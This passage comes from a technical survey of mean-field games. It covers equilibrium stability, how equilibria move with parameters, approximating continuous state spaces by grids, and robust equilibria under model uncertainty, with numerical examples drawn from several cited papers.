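*Approximation and perturbations of stable solutions to a stationary mean field game* (Berry, Ley and Silva, 2024) gives a test that applies to one equilibrium at a time, for a class of continuous-time games. The population variable in these games is a discounted average over time, so "stationary" has a slightly different meaning. The paper calls a solution stable if the equilibrium equations, linearised around it, have only the zero solution. A stable solution has no other solution arbitrarily close to it, and it changes smoothly when the initial distribution or the crowd's effect on costs changes a little.

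In the participation game, the corresponding test is whether the map from expected to actual participation has a slope other than 1 at the equilibrium. The middle equilibrium passes, with a slope of 1.24. "Stable" in this sense means that the equilibrium survives changes to the model, not that the population returns to it after a disturbance. A population slightly above the middle equilibrium moves up to 0.83, and one slightly below it falls to 0.

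### Ties between actions

When players choose from a finite list of actions, a small model error can make them all switch at once. *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (Neumann, 2019) shows that in such games, either two actions are equally good at some population distribution or the same action is best at every distribution. Robustness depends on whether a tie between actions occurs at the equilibrium and on how the population affects that tie.

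Take the all-or-nothing crowding game again, with β = 0.9 and θ = 0.8. Let an effort cost κ instead of 0.36, and let being in the crowded place cost

0.5 + λ(m − 0.5),

so that λ measures how much players dislike a crowd. An effort today saves 0.72 times this amount.

If λ = 0, players don't care about one another, and an effort saves 0.36. The policy and the population both jump when κ crosses that value. At κ = 0.359 everyone makes the effort and the crowded place is empty, while at κ = 0.361 nobody does and the crowded place holds 80% of the population. At exactly κ = 0.36, there is an equilibrium for every share of the population between 0 and 80% in the crowded place, and none of these equilibria is essential.

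If λ = 1, the best response to a fixed crowd of 0.5 still jumps at κ = 0.36, but the equilibrium doesn't. The crowd adjusts until players are indifferent again, which happens at

m = 0.5 + (κ − 0.36)/(0.72λ).

Raising κ by 0.001 increases the crowd by only 0.0014, and the share of players who make the effort falls from 37.5% to 37.3%. Because players dislike crowds, the crowd changes continuously with κ instead of jumping, but it changes rapidly if the dislike is weak. With λ = 0.01, the same error changes the crowd by 14 percentage points.

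This continuity depends on players mixing in the right proportions. The equilibrium distribution is robust here, but a policy that assigns every player the action with the lowest Q-value still changes abruptly with the slightest model error. Entropy regularisation would smooth the policy but introduce the bias described earlier.

If λ = −1, players like crowds, and there are equilibria at 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The ones at 0 and 0.8 don't move when κ changes by 0.001, because every player strictly prefers their current action. More generally, Neumann proves that an equilibrium without mixing is essential if its policy is the only optimal one and its distribution is robust when players keep to that policy. There is no comparable criterion for mixed equilibria, except that a unique equilibrium is always essential.

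Equilibria can disappear even when the action lists are finite. In one of Neumann's examples, customers choose between two mobile phone providers, and each provider becomes more useful as its market share grows. Customers pay a cost for as long as they are trying to switch, and a few switch by accident. The game has between one and five equilibria, depending on the parameters.

An error of less than 2% in the switching cost can remove market dominance from the model's predictions. Suppose the providers are equally good, customers switch at rate 0.9 if they try and 0.1 if they don't, and the discount rate is 0.1. By Neumann's formulas, a switching cost of 5.8 gives five equilibria, in which the first provider's share is 10%, 10.2%, 50%, 89.8% or 90%. At a cost of 5.9, customers of the smaller provider no longer find it worth switching even when the larger one has 90% of the market. Accidental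 switching evens out the shares, so only the 50% equilibrium remains.

### Tracking the smallest and largest equilibria

We can still say a good deal about how equilibria move in games where players want to do what others do. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (Adlakha and Johari, 2010) studies discrete-time discounted games in which higher states give higher payoffs, higher actions make higher states more likely, and both effects are stronger when the rest of the population is in higher states. Its examples include computer security, where protecting one machine is more worthwhile if the machines around it are also protected.

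In these games, a higher expected population makes players act in ways that lead to a higher actual population. Adlakha and Johari use this to prove that, among the equilibria in which players in higher states take higher actions, there is a smallest and a largest. If a parameter change strengthens the incentives to be in a high state, neither of these equilibria can fall. The proof does not require a contraction or a unique equilibrium.

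The participation game violates one of their conditions, since taking part is a burden when few others do. The same argument still works because the best effort never falls when m or θ rises.

| θ | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.825 | 0 | 0.816 | 0.825 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 0.775 | 0.83 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.478 | 0.90 |

The middle equilibrium moves in the opposite direction and much faster, falling by seven percentage points when θ rises from 0.83 to 0.84. An analyst who happened to compute this equilibrium would conclude that making participation easier reduces it.

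The largest equilibrium never falls as θ rises, but it jumps from 0 to 0.824 at the merging point. Knowing which way the equilibrium moves therefore does not limit how far it moves.

Dianetti, Federico and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Equilibria in Mean-Field Game Models for Large Oligopolies with Strategic Complementarities*, examine when such jumps can arise in a model of firms. The firms sell complementary goods, so each firm's price rises with average production. They invest to expand capacity, and a parameter ξ measures how strongly they affect one another. The model has discounting but a finite horizon, so its equilibria are paths over time instead of stationary distributions. If investment is capped, the model has a smallest and a largest equilibrium, and both rise with ξ.

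In their simulations, Dianetti and colleagues start from a guess at average production and repeatedly compute the firms' best response. With ξ = 3.8, low guesses lead to an equilibrium with little investment and high guesses to one in which capacity grows. They find two equilibria for a middle range of ξ and only one for lower or higher values. When interaction is weak, each firm mostly follows its own best plan. Dianetti and colleagues suggest that when interaction is very strong, the response to others becomes so steep that only one equilibrium is possible.

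An error in ξ near either end of the middle range can remove one of the two equilibria. The width of this range depends on the rest of the model. The range is considerably wider in a second version, where capacity does not tend to return to a normal level. The simulations may also miss some equilibria, because repeated best responses move away from equilibria like the middle one in the participation game.

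### Choosing among several equilibria

One way to choose a single equilibrium as the prediction is to ask which one players would reach by learning. *A Myopic Adjustment Process for Mean Field Games* (Neumann, 2020) proposes a process in which players always respond as if the current distribution would last forever. The rest points of this process are exactly the stationary equilibria. Under fairly broad conditions, a population that starts close enough to an equilibrium without mixing converges to it if the equilibrium policy is the only optimal one there. There is no such general result for equilibria at ties.

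With a switching cost of 5.8 in the phone example, the process leads to the 90% equilibrium if the first provider starts with more than 89.8% of the market. If it starts between 10.2% and 89.8%, its share goes to 50%. The two mixed equilibria are the boundaries between these regions, and a population reaches them only if it starts there.

Adlakha and Johari prove a similar result for their games under a continuity assumption. Players who respond in this way reach the smallest equilibrium if everyone starts in the lowest state, and the largest if everyone starts in the highest. Adlakha and Johari suggest that the low start fits a new security technology, which nobody uses at first. By the same reasoning, a new marketplace in the participation game would stay empty, even though an equilibrium with 83% participation exists.

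These rules make history part of the model, so the analyst can get history wrong too. Suppose participation starts at 78%. With θ = 0.83 it rises to 83%, but with θ = 0.829 it falls to zero, because the middle equilibrium is now at 78.3%, above the starting point. The high equilibrium still exists and the equilibria have hardly moved, but participation no longer reaches the high one.

Whether players can learn an equilibrium also depends on the timing of their adjustments. In the all-or-nothing crowding game with λ = 1, repeated best responses never reach the only equilibrium, but the crowd would settle there if players adjusted gradually in continuous time. A rule that rejects equilibria players can't learn would therefore reject this equilibrium under repeated best responses and accept it under gradual adjustment.

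More fundamentally, learning rules of this kind assume that players don't look ahead. In the participation game, players are rewarded for effort only in the next period, so players with foresight care about next period's participation, not today's. If they all expected it, participation could rise from 0 to 83% in one period and fall back to 0 in the next. Past participation therefore gives no reason to prefer one equilibrium over another.

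Some games do limit how players with foresight can behave in the long run. For the continuous-time potential games described earlier, Höfer constructs a quantity that never rises along an equilibrium path, and uses it to show that the population can't cycle forever. Any distribution that the population keeps returning close to must be a stationary equilibrium. If there are several stationary equilibria, however, this doesn't determine which one the population approaches, or whether it settles on one at all.

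Another rule is to choose the equilibrium that is best for the players. Dianetti and colleagues show that this is the largest one if a firm's revenue rises with average production. No firm can bring it about alone, so using this rule means assuming that something coordinates the firms. In the paper's simulations, the initial guess is the "coordination device", but real firms would need a shared reason to expect high production.

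An analyst can also select an equilibrium unintentionally by choosing a particular algorithm. Berry and colleagues prove that Newton's method, which solves a linearised version of the equations at each step, converges to any stable solution if it starts close enough. In the participation game, it would find the middle equilibrium as easily as the others, while repeated best responses would reach it only if they started there.

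Without evidence about how players form expectations, the analyst can report a range instead. If raising a parameter raises both the smallest and the largest equilibrium, the analyst only needs to compute the smallest at the parameter's lowest plausible value and the largest at its highest. For θ between 0.82 and 0.84, the range in the participation game is 0 to 84%.

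## Can a continuous state space be replaced by a grid?

An analyst who knows the true model exactly may still have to compute with a wrong one. A player's state can take infinitely many values if it is a position, a price or a stock of capital. Value iteration would then have to update a Q-function with infinitely many entries and a distribution that no finite list of numbers can describe. To run the computation, the analyst has to replace the true model with a finite game that treats nearby states as one.

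The finite game is a misspecified version of the original, but here the analyst controls the size of the error. Aydın and Saldi therefore use their robustness theorem to approximate the original game. They build games on finer and finer grids, show that the costs and transition laws approach the true ones, and conclude that the equilibria do too.

### From the continuum to a grid

The construction requires a compact state space, with distances scaled so that no two states are more than 1 apart. It has six steps:

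1. Choose finitely many grid points, so that every state is less than 1/n from at least one of them.
2. Assign each state to its nearest grid point. The states that share a grid point form a cell, which is less than 2/n across.
3. Set the cost of an action at a grid point to its average cost over the cell. The analyst can choose the weights.
4. Set the probability of moving from one grid point to another to the average probability, over states in the first cell, of landing in the second cell.
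5. Solve the finite game by value iteration.
6. Extend the policy to all states, by letting a player in any state take the action that is optimal at the nearest grid point.

The number n measures how fine the grid is. In a d-dimensional cube, the number of grid points grows like nᵈ. The actions stay continuous because the best response could jump if there were only finitely many actions.

### How far apart are two grid points?

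Value iteration is sure to work on the grid if the finite game satisfies the earlier conditions k < 1 and k₁ < k₂. The constants in these conditions are rates per unit of distance, so they depend on how one measures distance between grid points.

Keeping the original distance can make the constants grow without bound, because grid points may be much closer together than their cells are wide. In an example of Aydın and Saldi, the closest grid points in [0, 1] are 1/n² apart. Averaging over a cell can change a cost by up to L₂/n, so their bound on the cost difference between two such points is 2L₂/n + L₂/n². Dividing by the distance gives a constant of L₂(2n + 1), which is 21 times the original for n = 10 and 201 times for n = 100.

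They therefore use the discrete metric, which puts any two different grid points 1 apart. The costs at two grid points differ by at most L₂(1 + 2/n), and since the points are 1 apart, this is also the bound per unit of distance. The constants K₂ and K_F also grow by the factor 1 + 2/n. This factor tends to 1, so every sufficiently fine grid satisfies the conditions if the true game does.

But the discrete metric treats neighbouring grid points as if they were at opposite ends of the state space. A tiny change in where players land then counts as large if it carries them across a cell border, and continuity in W₁ doesn't prevent this. Suppose players on [0, 1] move from x to 0.196 + 0.02x, whatever action they take. They all converge to 0.2, so the true game has one equilibrium. Now divide the interval into ten equal cells, with grid points at their midpoints 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. Players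 in the cell around 0.15 land between 0.198 and 0.2, and players in the cell around 0.25 land between 0.2 and 0.202, so both groups stay in their cells. Any split of the population between 0.15 and 0.25 is therefore an equilibrium of the grid game.

Assumption 2 of Aydın and Saldi excludes this case by limiting how fast the transition law can change in total variation (defined here as twice the largest difference in probability). A small change in state or effort can then move only a small share of the probability across any border. The assumption also extends the strong convexity and slope conditions to all Q-functions within a fixed bound, including those that jump at cell borders.

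This is a much stronger requirement than continuity in W₁. It rules out games in which a player's state or effort determines the next state without noise. Even with noise, effort can have only a small effect. If the next position is uniform on an interval of width w, and a unit of effort shifts the interval by s, then K₁ and K₂ are both at least 2s/w, so k < 1 requires s < w/4.

The extra equilibria in the example matter little, since all are within 0.05 of the true one. Continuity in total variation is needed more to guarantee that value iteration can solve the grid game than to make the solution accurate. If the true game has a unique equilibrium and unique best actions, Theorem 5 implies that any equilibria of the grid games will approach the true one, even when the law is continuous only in W₁.

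### A crowding game on a line

To see the effect of the factor 1 + 2/n, let positions x in the crowding game run from 0, the quiet end, to 1, the crowded end. Let m be the average position, and let the cost per period be mx + a²/2. With probability θ(1 − a), a player's next position y is drawn from the density 2y, which puts more weight near the crowded end. Otherwise it is drawn from the density 2(1 − y), which puts more weight near the quiet end.

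Take β = 0.9 and θ = 0.2. The two densities have means 2/3 and 1/3, so the best effort is a = βθm/3 = 0.06m. Consistency requires m = 1/3 + 0.2(1 − a)/3, which gives m = 0.4/1.004 ≈ 0.3984. The constants are K₁ = K₂ = 0.2, K_F = 0.18 and L₁ = L₂ = ρ = 1. The table compares the true game with grids of 10 and 100 equal cells, where each cell has a grid point at its midpoint.

| | n = 10 | n = 100 | True game |
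|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 + 2/n | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1 |
| k | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| k₁ | 0.432 | 0.367 | 0.360 |
| k₂ | 0.365 | 0.426 | 0.433 |
| Is k₁ < k₂? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average position in equilibrium | 0.39943 | 0.39842 | 0.39841 |
| W₁ distance from true distribution | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0 |

With these constants, the grid with n = 10 is too coarse, and the condition first holds at n = 20. But the factor isn't needed. It arises because the proof bounds the distance between states in two different cells by going through both grid points. No two states are more than 1 apart, so 1 is already a bound. Without the factor, the condition also holds at n = 10.

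In this game, the uniqueness theorem covers θ up to about 0.42 when its constants are measured in W₁, but only up to 0.21 when they are measured in total variation.

Making the cells ten times narrower reduces the error in the average position by a factor of 100, because rounding errors on either side of a midpoint nearly cancel. The W₁ distance falls only by a factor of ten, because rounding moves players an average of a quarter of a cell width and W₁ counts these movements regardless of direction.

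### Back to the continuum

Theorem 2, the robustness theorem, compares games on the same state space, so Aydın and Saldi extend each finite game to the continuous state space. In the extended game, every state has the costs and transition probabilities of its grid point, and players always move to grid points. Its Q-functions are constant within each cell and jump at the borders. The contraction theorem assumes Q-functions that change gradually with the state, so it doesn't apply to the extended game.

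Convergence in the extended game instead follows from convergence in the finite one. If value iteration starts from a Q-function that is constant on each cell and a distribution on the grid points, every round in the extended game reproduces a round in the finite game. The errors in Q are the same size in both games, and the error in the distribution is no larger in the original distance than in the discrete metric. Aydın and Saldi also show that the equilibria of the two games correspond, so one game has a unique equilibrium exactly when the other does.

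Theorem 4 shows that, under Assumption 2 with k < 1 and k₁ < k₂, the equilibria of the extended games converge to the equilibrium of the true game as the grid gets finer. Corollary 3, like Theorem 3, allows for stopping early. A fine enough grid and enough rounds give a policy and a distribution within any chosen distance ε of the true equilibrium in W₁.

The proof uses Theorem 2 and, since a grid also changes the costs, the earlier remark about converging costs. The missing uniformity in the proof of Theorem 2 is not a problem here, because the constants of the grid games approach those of the true game, so all sufficiently fine grids share one contraction factor below 1. A finer grid requires more computation per round, but the bound on the number of rounds stays the same.

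### How fast does the error shrink?

Aydın and Saldi give no rate of convergence, but the earlier bound δ/(1 − q) supplies one. Start from the equilibrium of the extended game and compare one round of that game with one round of the true game:

- Averaging over a cell changes the cost by at most 2L₂/n.
- It changes the transition law by at most 2K₂/n in total variation, and hence the discounted future cost by at most 2βK₂/n times the largest possible total cost.
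- It changes the slopes that determine the best action by at most 2K_F/n, so the action moves by at most 2K_F/(ρn).
- Rounding the next state to a grid point moves it by less than 1/n.

Every term is proportional to 1/n, so δ is too. The equilibrium computed on the grid is therefore within a constant times 1/n of the true one. This is a short derivation under the assumptions of Theorem 4, not a published theorem.

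Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015) proved a rate of the same order for a single decision-maker in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes*. With N well-placed grid points in d dimensions, the total discounted cost of the policy computed on the grid exceeds that of the best policy by at most a constant times N^(−1/d). The constant can be very large, since it grows like 1/(1 − β)³. If β = 0.9, the states lie in [0, 1], costs are between 0 and 1 with a slope of at most 1, and the next state doesn't depend on the current one, the bound is about 6,610/N. Total discounted costs never exceed 10 in this example, so the bound is uninformative unless the grid has more than 661 points.

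The order N^(−1/d) can't be improved in general. Saldi and colleagues show this with a player whose cost is the distance between the action and the current state. Noise spreads the state over a continuum. The ideal policy matches the state exactly and has zero cost. A policy computed on N cells uses at most N different actions, so its action usually differs from the state, by an average distance of at least a constant times N^(−1/d). At this rate, halving the error takes twice as many cells in one dimension but 16 times as many in four.

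Single-player results also cover non-compact state spaces. Saldi and colleagues combine all states outside a large compact set into one extra state, then let the set grow. They prove convergence but give no rate. *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* (2025) gives explicit error bounds for unbounded spaces. The method of Aydın and Saldi doesn't extend as easily, because total variation no longer bounds W₁ when distances are unbounded. Moving 1% of the population far enough can make the change in W₁ arbitrarily large while the change in total variation stays small.

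### Grids for continuous-time games

In continuous time, the standard approach is to replace the derivatives in the two equilibrium equations with differences between neighbouring grid points. Achdou, Camilli and Capuzzo-Dolcetta (2012), in *Mean Field Games: Convergence of a Finite Difference Method*, study schemes of this kind whose discrete equations have the same structure as the continuous ones, so the usual uniqueness proof from monotonicity also works on the grid. Players in their stationary games minimise long-run average costs, so the results don't carry over directly to discounted costs. They also note that these methods need too much computing power in four or more dimensions.

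*Some error estimates for semidiscrete finite element approximations of stable solutions* (2025) describes the convergence results for these early schemes as qualitative, meaning without rates. Error bounds for stationary games exist for finite element methods, which approximate the solution by simple functions on small pieces of the state space. Some of these bounds don't require monotonicity and apply near a solution that is stable in the sense of the previous section.

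For games with a finite horizon, *On the convergence rates of generalized conditional gradient method* (2026) proves errors of order Δt + (Δx)² when the solution is smooth enough, where Δt is the time step and Δx the grid spacing. The constant in its basic bound depends on the number of iterations, whereas the grid games of Aydın and Saldi all have the same contraction factor. *Mean field games master equations* (2022) compares finite-horizon games on n points with their continuous limit and bounds the difference in players' optimal costs by a constant times ω(1/n), where the function ω depends on how smooth the problem is.

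One can also discretise time and leave the states continuous. *Discretization and Vanishing Discount Problems for First-order Mean Field Games* (2025) does this for stationary discounted games without noise and proves that certain sequences of solutions converge as the time step shrinks. Bakaryan, Gomes and Sánchez Morgado (2021), in *Discrete Approximation of Stationary Mean Field Games*, treat games with noise and long-run average costs. In each step of length τ, a player chooses a velocity q and moves from x to x + τq plus Gaussian noise with variance 2τ. The paper proves convergence as τ goes to zero but gives no rate.

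The result is a discrete-time mean-field game on a continuum, so solving it on a computer still requires a grid. Theorem 4 would not justify that grid when the time step τ is short, even if costs were discounted and actions bounded. As τ shrinks, the noise becomes narrower, and a small change in position has a larger effect in total variation. In one dimension, K₂ is at least about 1/√(πτ). For τ = 0.01 this bound is 5.6, but k < 1 requires K₂ to be below 1.

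## How should players act if they know the model may be wrong?

So far, the players have trusted the assumed model, but a player in the crowding game may know only that θ, the chance of landing in the crowded place without effort, is between 0.7 and 0.9. A cautious player chooses the effort that does best at the worst value in that range, 0.9. If everyone does this, the formulas for θ = 0.9 give an effort of 0.422 and an expected crowd of 0.521. If θ is really 0.8, the crowd is only 0.463, the same as in the earlier case where players wrongly believed that θ was 0.9.

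### Planning for the worst law

*Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*, by Liang, Zhou, Zhuang and Zou, traces this kind of caution to economics and operations research. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, in which a person who can't settle on one probability considers several and judges each option by its lowest expected payoff. Someone who thinks a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 would value a bet that pays $10 on heads at $4, and would value the same bet on tails at $4 too, although no single probability justifies both values. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into macroeconomics to handle uncertain model parameters. Operations researchers developed robust Markov decision processes, in which a single decision-maker knows only that the transition law belongs to an uncertainty set.

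It helps to imagine an opponent, whom theorists call nature, who picks the law after seeing the player's action. For a fixed population distribution μ, the lowest cost V(x) that a player in state x can guarantee satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(x) = minₐ max_p [ c(x, a, μ) + β Σ_y p(y) V(y) ],

where p ranges over 𝒫(x, a, μ), the set of possible distributions of the next state. Nature's part is often easy to solve. Suppose the next state will cost 1, 2 or 5 from then on, with assumed probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and nature may change these by 0.2 in total. Nature takes 0.1 from the cheapest state and gives it to the dearest, which raises the expected cost from 2.1 to 2.5.

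The equation lets nature choose separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. Nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, so one can update each state by itself, using the old values of V. An update shrinks the difference between two guesses at V by the factor β, as in an ordinary decision problem, so value iteration converges. If nature had to commit to one law for all states, its worst choice would depend on how often the player visits each state. Those frequencies depend on the whole policy and on the law itself, so the state-by-state method would no longer work.

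Rectangularity can make players too pessimistic. Suppose that rain floods either the north road or the south road each day, but never both. A commuter who drives north in the morning and south in the evening meets at most one flood a day, but a rectangular set allows for two. In the crowding game rectangularity does not have this effect, because θ = 0.9 is the worst value in both places and at every effort below 1.

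### Three definitions of equilibrium

In a mean-field game, the unknown law also governs how the other players' states change. A definition of equilibrium therefore has to specify what players assume about the population when they look for the worst-case law.

*Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Langner, Neufeld and Park, 2024) studies games that end after a fixed number of periods. Players take the path of the population as given and find their best policy against the worst law, working backwards from the last period. In equilibrium, this policy and a worst law must generate that same path.

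Wang carries the idea over to stationary games with discounting. A stationary robust mean-field equilibrium consists of a distribution μ, a policy π and a law p such that

- π has the lowest worst-case cost when the population stays at μ;
- p is a worst law against π;
- μ reproduces itself when everyone follows π and moves according to p.

In the crowding game these are a crowd of 0.521, an effort of 0.422 and the law with θ = 0.9.

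Both papers prove that an equilibrium exists. Wang assumes finitely many states and actions, a bounded reward that depends continuously on the population, and uncertainty sets that are non-empty, convex and compact and vary continuously with the population. Langner and colleagues make similar assumptions but also limit how fast rewards and uncertainty sets change with the population. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that return a set of points. The theorem requires these sets to be convex, and they are, because if two laws are equally bad for a player, so is any mixture of them. Wang's model has no last period to work backwards from, and Wang uses a different fixed-point argument. Neither theorem needs a contraction or guarantees that the equilibrium is unique.

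In Liang and colleagues' model, every law that nature can choose moves the player and the population together, so players can't be sure where the population will be next period. They may therefore let their actions depend on the population distribution they observe. This makes it harder to prove that an equilibrium exists, because the set of policies that depend continuously on the distribution is not compact, and a best response may jump as the distribution changes. Whether an equilibrium exists in general is still an open question, although one exists in every version with finitely many players.

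| | Langner and colleagues | Wang | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Finite | Infinite, discounted | Infinite, discounted |
| Population while nature chooses | On a fixed path | At a fixed distribution | Moves with each candidate law |
| Law that drives the population in equilibrium | The worst law | The worst law | Any possible law; players plan for the worst |
| Policy depends on | Date and own state | Own state | Own state and current distribution |
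| Existence of an equilibrium | Proved | Proved | Open in general |
| Algorithm | Iteration without a convergence proof | Iteration with a convergence proof | None |

### Should players take the population's path as given?

Liang and colleagues object that the 2024 definition requires players to commit in advance to a policy suited to one path of the population. If the true law is not the worst one, the population leaves this path, and the policy doesn't specify how players should respond. They call the solution "likely time-inconsistent", meaning players may later want to abandon their plan. They also argue that the definition neglects individual incentives, because it leaves out how nature's choice for one player is tied to its effect on everyone else.

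Their solvable example shows how players can respond to the population instead. There are two states, and state 2 is permanent. A player in state 1 who makes effort u moves to state 2 with probability within ε of u. If a share v of players is in state 2, every player's payoff per period is vu − u²/2, whatever their own state. A player's effort today affects the future only through their own state, which doesn't affect their payoff, so each player maximises the current payoff by choosing u = v.

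Everyone earns more when v is high, so the worst law makes the move to state 2 as unlikely as possible, with probability max(0, v − ε). The example assumes that β(2 + ε) = 1, which makes the guaranteed total payoff simple:

V(v) = v²/(2(1 − β)) if v ≤ ε,

V(v) = v/(2β) − ε/(2(1 − β)) if v > ε.

When ε = 0.2, β is about 0.455. If v starts at 0.15, the worst law keeps it there forever. If v starts at 0.3, it rises to 0.37 and then 0.477 under the worst law, but to 0.51 and then 0.760 if players move with probability exactly u. Players who follow the rule u = v adjust their effort to the current v. A player who had committed to the efforts for the worst path would choose 0.37 in the second period, when 0.51 would be best, and lose about 0.01.

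In this game, fixing the path also means that nothing nature does to a single player affects that player's payoff, so every possible law counts as a worst law. An equilibrium path that starts at 0.3 can then continue to any share between 0.37 and 0.65. Under the stationary version of the definition, every share from 0 to 0.2 is an equilibrium, and so is a share of 1. Without uncertainty, only 0 and 1 would be equilibria.

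To show that the two definitions can recommend different actions, Liang and colleagues add a final reward to a one-period version of the game. Players still in state 1 at the end receive half the square of the final share in state 2. With v = 0.3, ε = 0.2 and β = 0.9, the fixed-path equilibrium has an effort of 0.162 and a predicted final share of 0.554. A law that makes the move out of state 1 likely hurts a player who moves, because they lose the reward, but it also moves more of the others to state 2, which makes the reward larger. If both effects are counted, the worst law for a player whose effort is 0.162 leaves everyone in state 1. A player who alone raises their effort to 0.26 then increases their guaranteed payoff from 0.0760 to 0.0807, or about 6%.

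Liang and colleagues conclude that the fixed-path procedure "lacks genuine game-theoretic content", but the example doesn't prove this. An effort of 0.162 is optimal by the criterion it was meant to satisfy, and the deviation is profitable only by the other criterion.

Langner and colleagues responded in a revision dated 17 November 2026, explaining that they fix the population's path first, as in ordinary mean-field games, and require it to match players' behaviour only in equilibrium. They also point out that the rival paper has no general existence theorem. They do not mention precommitment or time inconsistency. They could have replied to the latter objection that their policies come from a backward recursion, so the rest of the plan remains optimal as long as the population stays on the predicted path. But the population will usually leave that path, because the true law is rarely the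 worst one. The objection also applies to Wang's definition, which holds the population fixed too.

How much this matters depends on the game. In the crowding game, both approaches give an effort of 0.422. Next period's crowd depends only on today's efforts and θ, so players who fear θ = 0.9 expect it to be 0.521 even if they see a crowd of 0.463 today. If players trust the crowd they see and fear the worst law only for their own moves, the effort is 0.81m, and the crowd settles at 0.485 when the true θ is 0.8.

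### Wang's algorithm

To compute a stationary robust equilibrium, Wang starts from a guess at μ and repeats four steps:

1. Holding μ fixed, iterate the robust Bellman equation until V hardly changes.
2. In each state, choose the best action, and for each state and action, find a worst law.
3. Push the population one period forward under these actions and laws, which gives a distribution F(μ).
4. Move μ a fraction α of the way towards F(μ).

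Let K_μ(y | x) be the probability of moving from x to y under the actions and laws from step 2. The convergence theorem uses two constants. The first, ρ_mix, bounds the total variation distance between the next-state distributions of players who start in different states, so it is small if players quickly forget where they started. The other, L_K, limits how fast K_μ changes with μ, measuring both changes by the sum of absolute differences in probability. If

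ρ = ρ_mix + L_K < 1,

then F is a contraction and has a unique fixed point. After k rounds, the distance to it is at most (1 − α(1 − ρ))ᵏ times the initial distance. If each round also has an error of up to ε, the iteration still ends up within ε/(1 − ρ) of the fixed point, a bound of the same form as δ/(1 − q) earlier.

The same argument applies to the crowding game, although effort there is continuous. Players' starting points don't affect where they go, so ρ_mix = 0. With θ = 0.9, L_K = βλθ² = 0.729, so the condition holds. With α = 1, each round multiplies the error by 0.729. With α = 1/2, the theorem guarantees only a factor of 0.865, but the actual factor is 0.136 because averaging nearly cancels the overshoot, as it did in ordinary value iteration. If players mind the crowd twice as much, ρ is 1.458 and the theorem no longer applies, but the iteration with α = 1/2 still converges.

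The condition is much harder to meet when players choose from a finite list of actions, as Wang assumes. The best response can then jump, and if the jump changes where players go, no finite L_K exists. The condition therefore excludes most games in which the crowd affects which action is best. The worst law can jump too. When the uncertainty set contains all laws within some radius of an assumed one, Wang shows only that the iteration gets within a distance proportional to the radius. With a radius of 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, that distance is 0.4 out of a possible 2.

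Wang also offers a version in which players mix smoothly between actions. It replaces L_K with L_p + 2L_Q/τ, where L_p and L_Q limit how fast the worst law and the Q-function change with the population, and τ is the amount of smoothing. Smoothing introduces two errors. With |A| actions, the policy's guaranteed payoff is within τ ln|A|/(1 − β) of the best possible. The payoff under the law that the algorithm selects can exceed the policy's true worst case by up to 2β/(1 − β) times that amount. With two actions and β = 0.9, τ must be at most about 0.0008 to keep the second bound below 0.1. L_Q must then be below about 0.0004 to satisfy the contraction condition, so the population could have almost no influence on the Q-function.

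### A test on a ring

Wang compares robust and ordinary equilibria in a simulated game on a ring of states. In each period a player either stays put or tries to move one step clockwise, and may slip. Players earn a reward for reaching a goal state, and lose one amount proportional to the share of players in the state where they land and another for the action they take. The uncertainty sets contain all probability distributions within a given radius of the assumed one, measured either by the sum of absolute differences in probability or by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

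The assumed law also sends each player to a uniformly random state with probability η. This makes players' later states depend less on where they started, which helps with the convergence condition. Without uncertainty, ρ_mix is at most 1 − η, and a radius of r in absolute differences raises this bound to 1 − η + r. In the Kullback–Leibler version, nature can never send players to a state that has zero probability under the assumed law, but the random moves give every state on this ring a positive probability.

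The experiment computes the robust equilibrium for one radius and the ordinary equilibrium for the assumed law. It then finds the worst-case value of each equilibrium policy for a range of radii. Under both distance measures, the ordinary policy's value falls steeply as the radius grows, while the robust policy's value is much more stable.

The robust policy's advantage at the planning radius is unsurprising, because the test uses the worst-case criterion that the policy optimises. Its advantage at radii it was not designed for is more informative. However, the uncertainty sets on the ring don't depend on the population, so the players affect one another only through the congestion penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a crowd also changes how players move, which could amplify a model error.

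### The price of caution

The table compares players in the crowding game who plan for θ = 0.8 with players who plan for θ = 0.9. The last two columns show how much a single player who knew the true θ could save by deviating.

| True θ | Crowd, plan 0.8 | Crowd, plan 0.9 | Cost, plan 0.8 | Cost, plan 0.9 | Saving, plan 0.8 | Saving, plan 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.444 | 0.405 | 2.64 | 2.53 | 0.037 | 0.139 |
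| 0.8 | 0.508 | 0.463 | 3.24 | 3.03 | 0 | 0.039 |
| 0.9 | 0.571 | 0.521 | 3.93 | 3.60 | 0.047 | 0 |

Caution guarantees a cost of at most 3.60 for any θ in the range. It also makes everyone better off at all three values, because players otherwise make too little effort. But if θ is 0.7, a cautious player makes far more effort than is individually worthwhile, and could cut their own cost by 0.139 by making less. Players who wanted to limit this possible saving would plan for a θ of about 0.81, which keeps it to at most 0.041.

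In the participation game, caution hurts everyone. Suppose θ is 0.84, but players know only that it is between 0.82 and 0.84. At 0.84 there is an equilibrium in which 84% take part, and everyone is better off by about 6.6 in total than with no participation. When many others take part, the worst value is 0.82, because it makes taking part less likely. The only equilibrium at 0.82 is zero participation, as shown earlier, so players who expect the worst law to hold for everyone stay out. If they expected it to apply only to their own moves and trusted that 84% would take part, full effort would still be optimal and the marketplace would survive.

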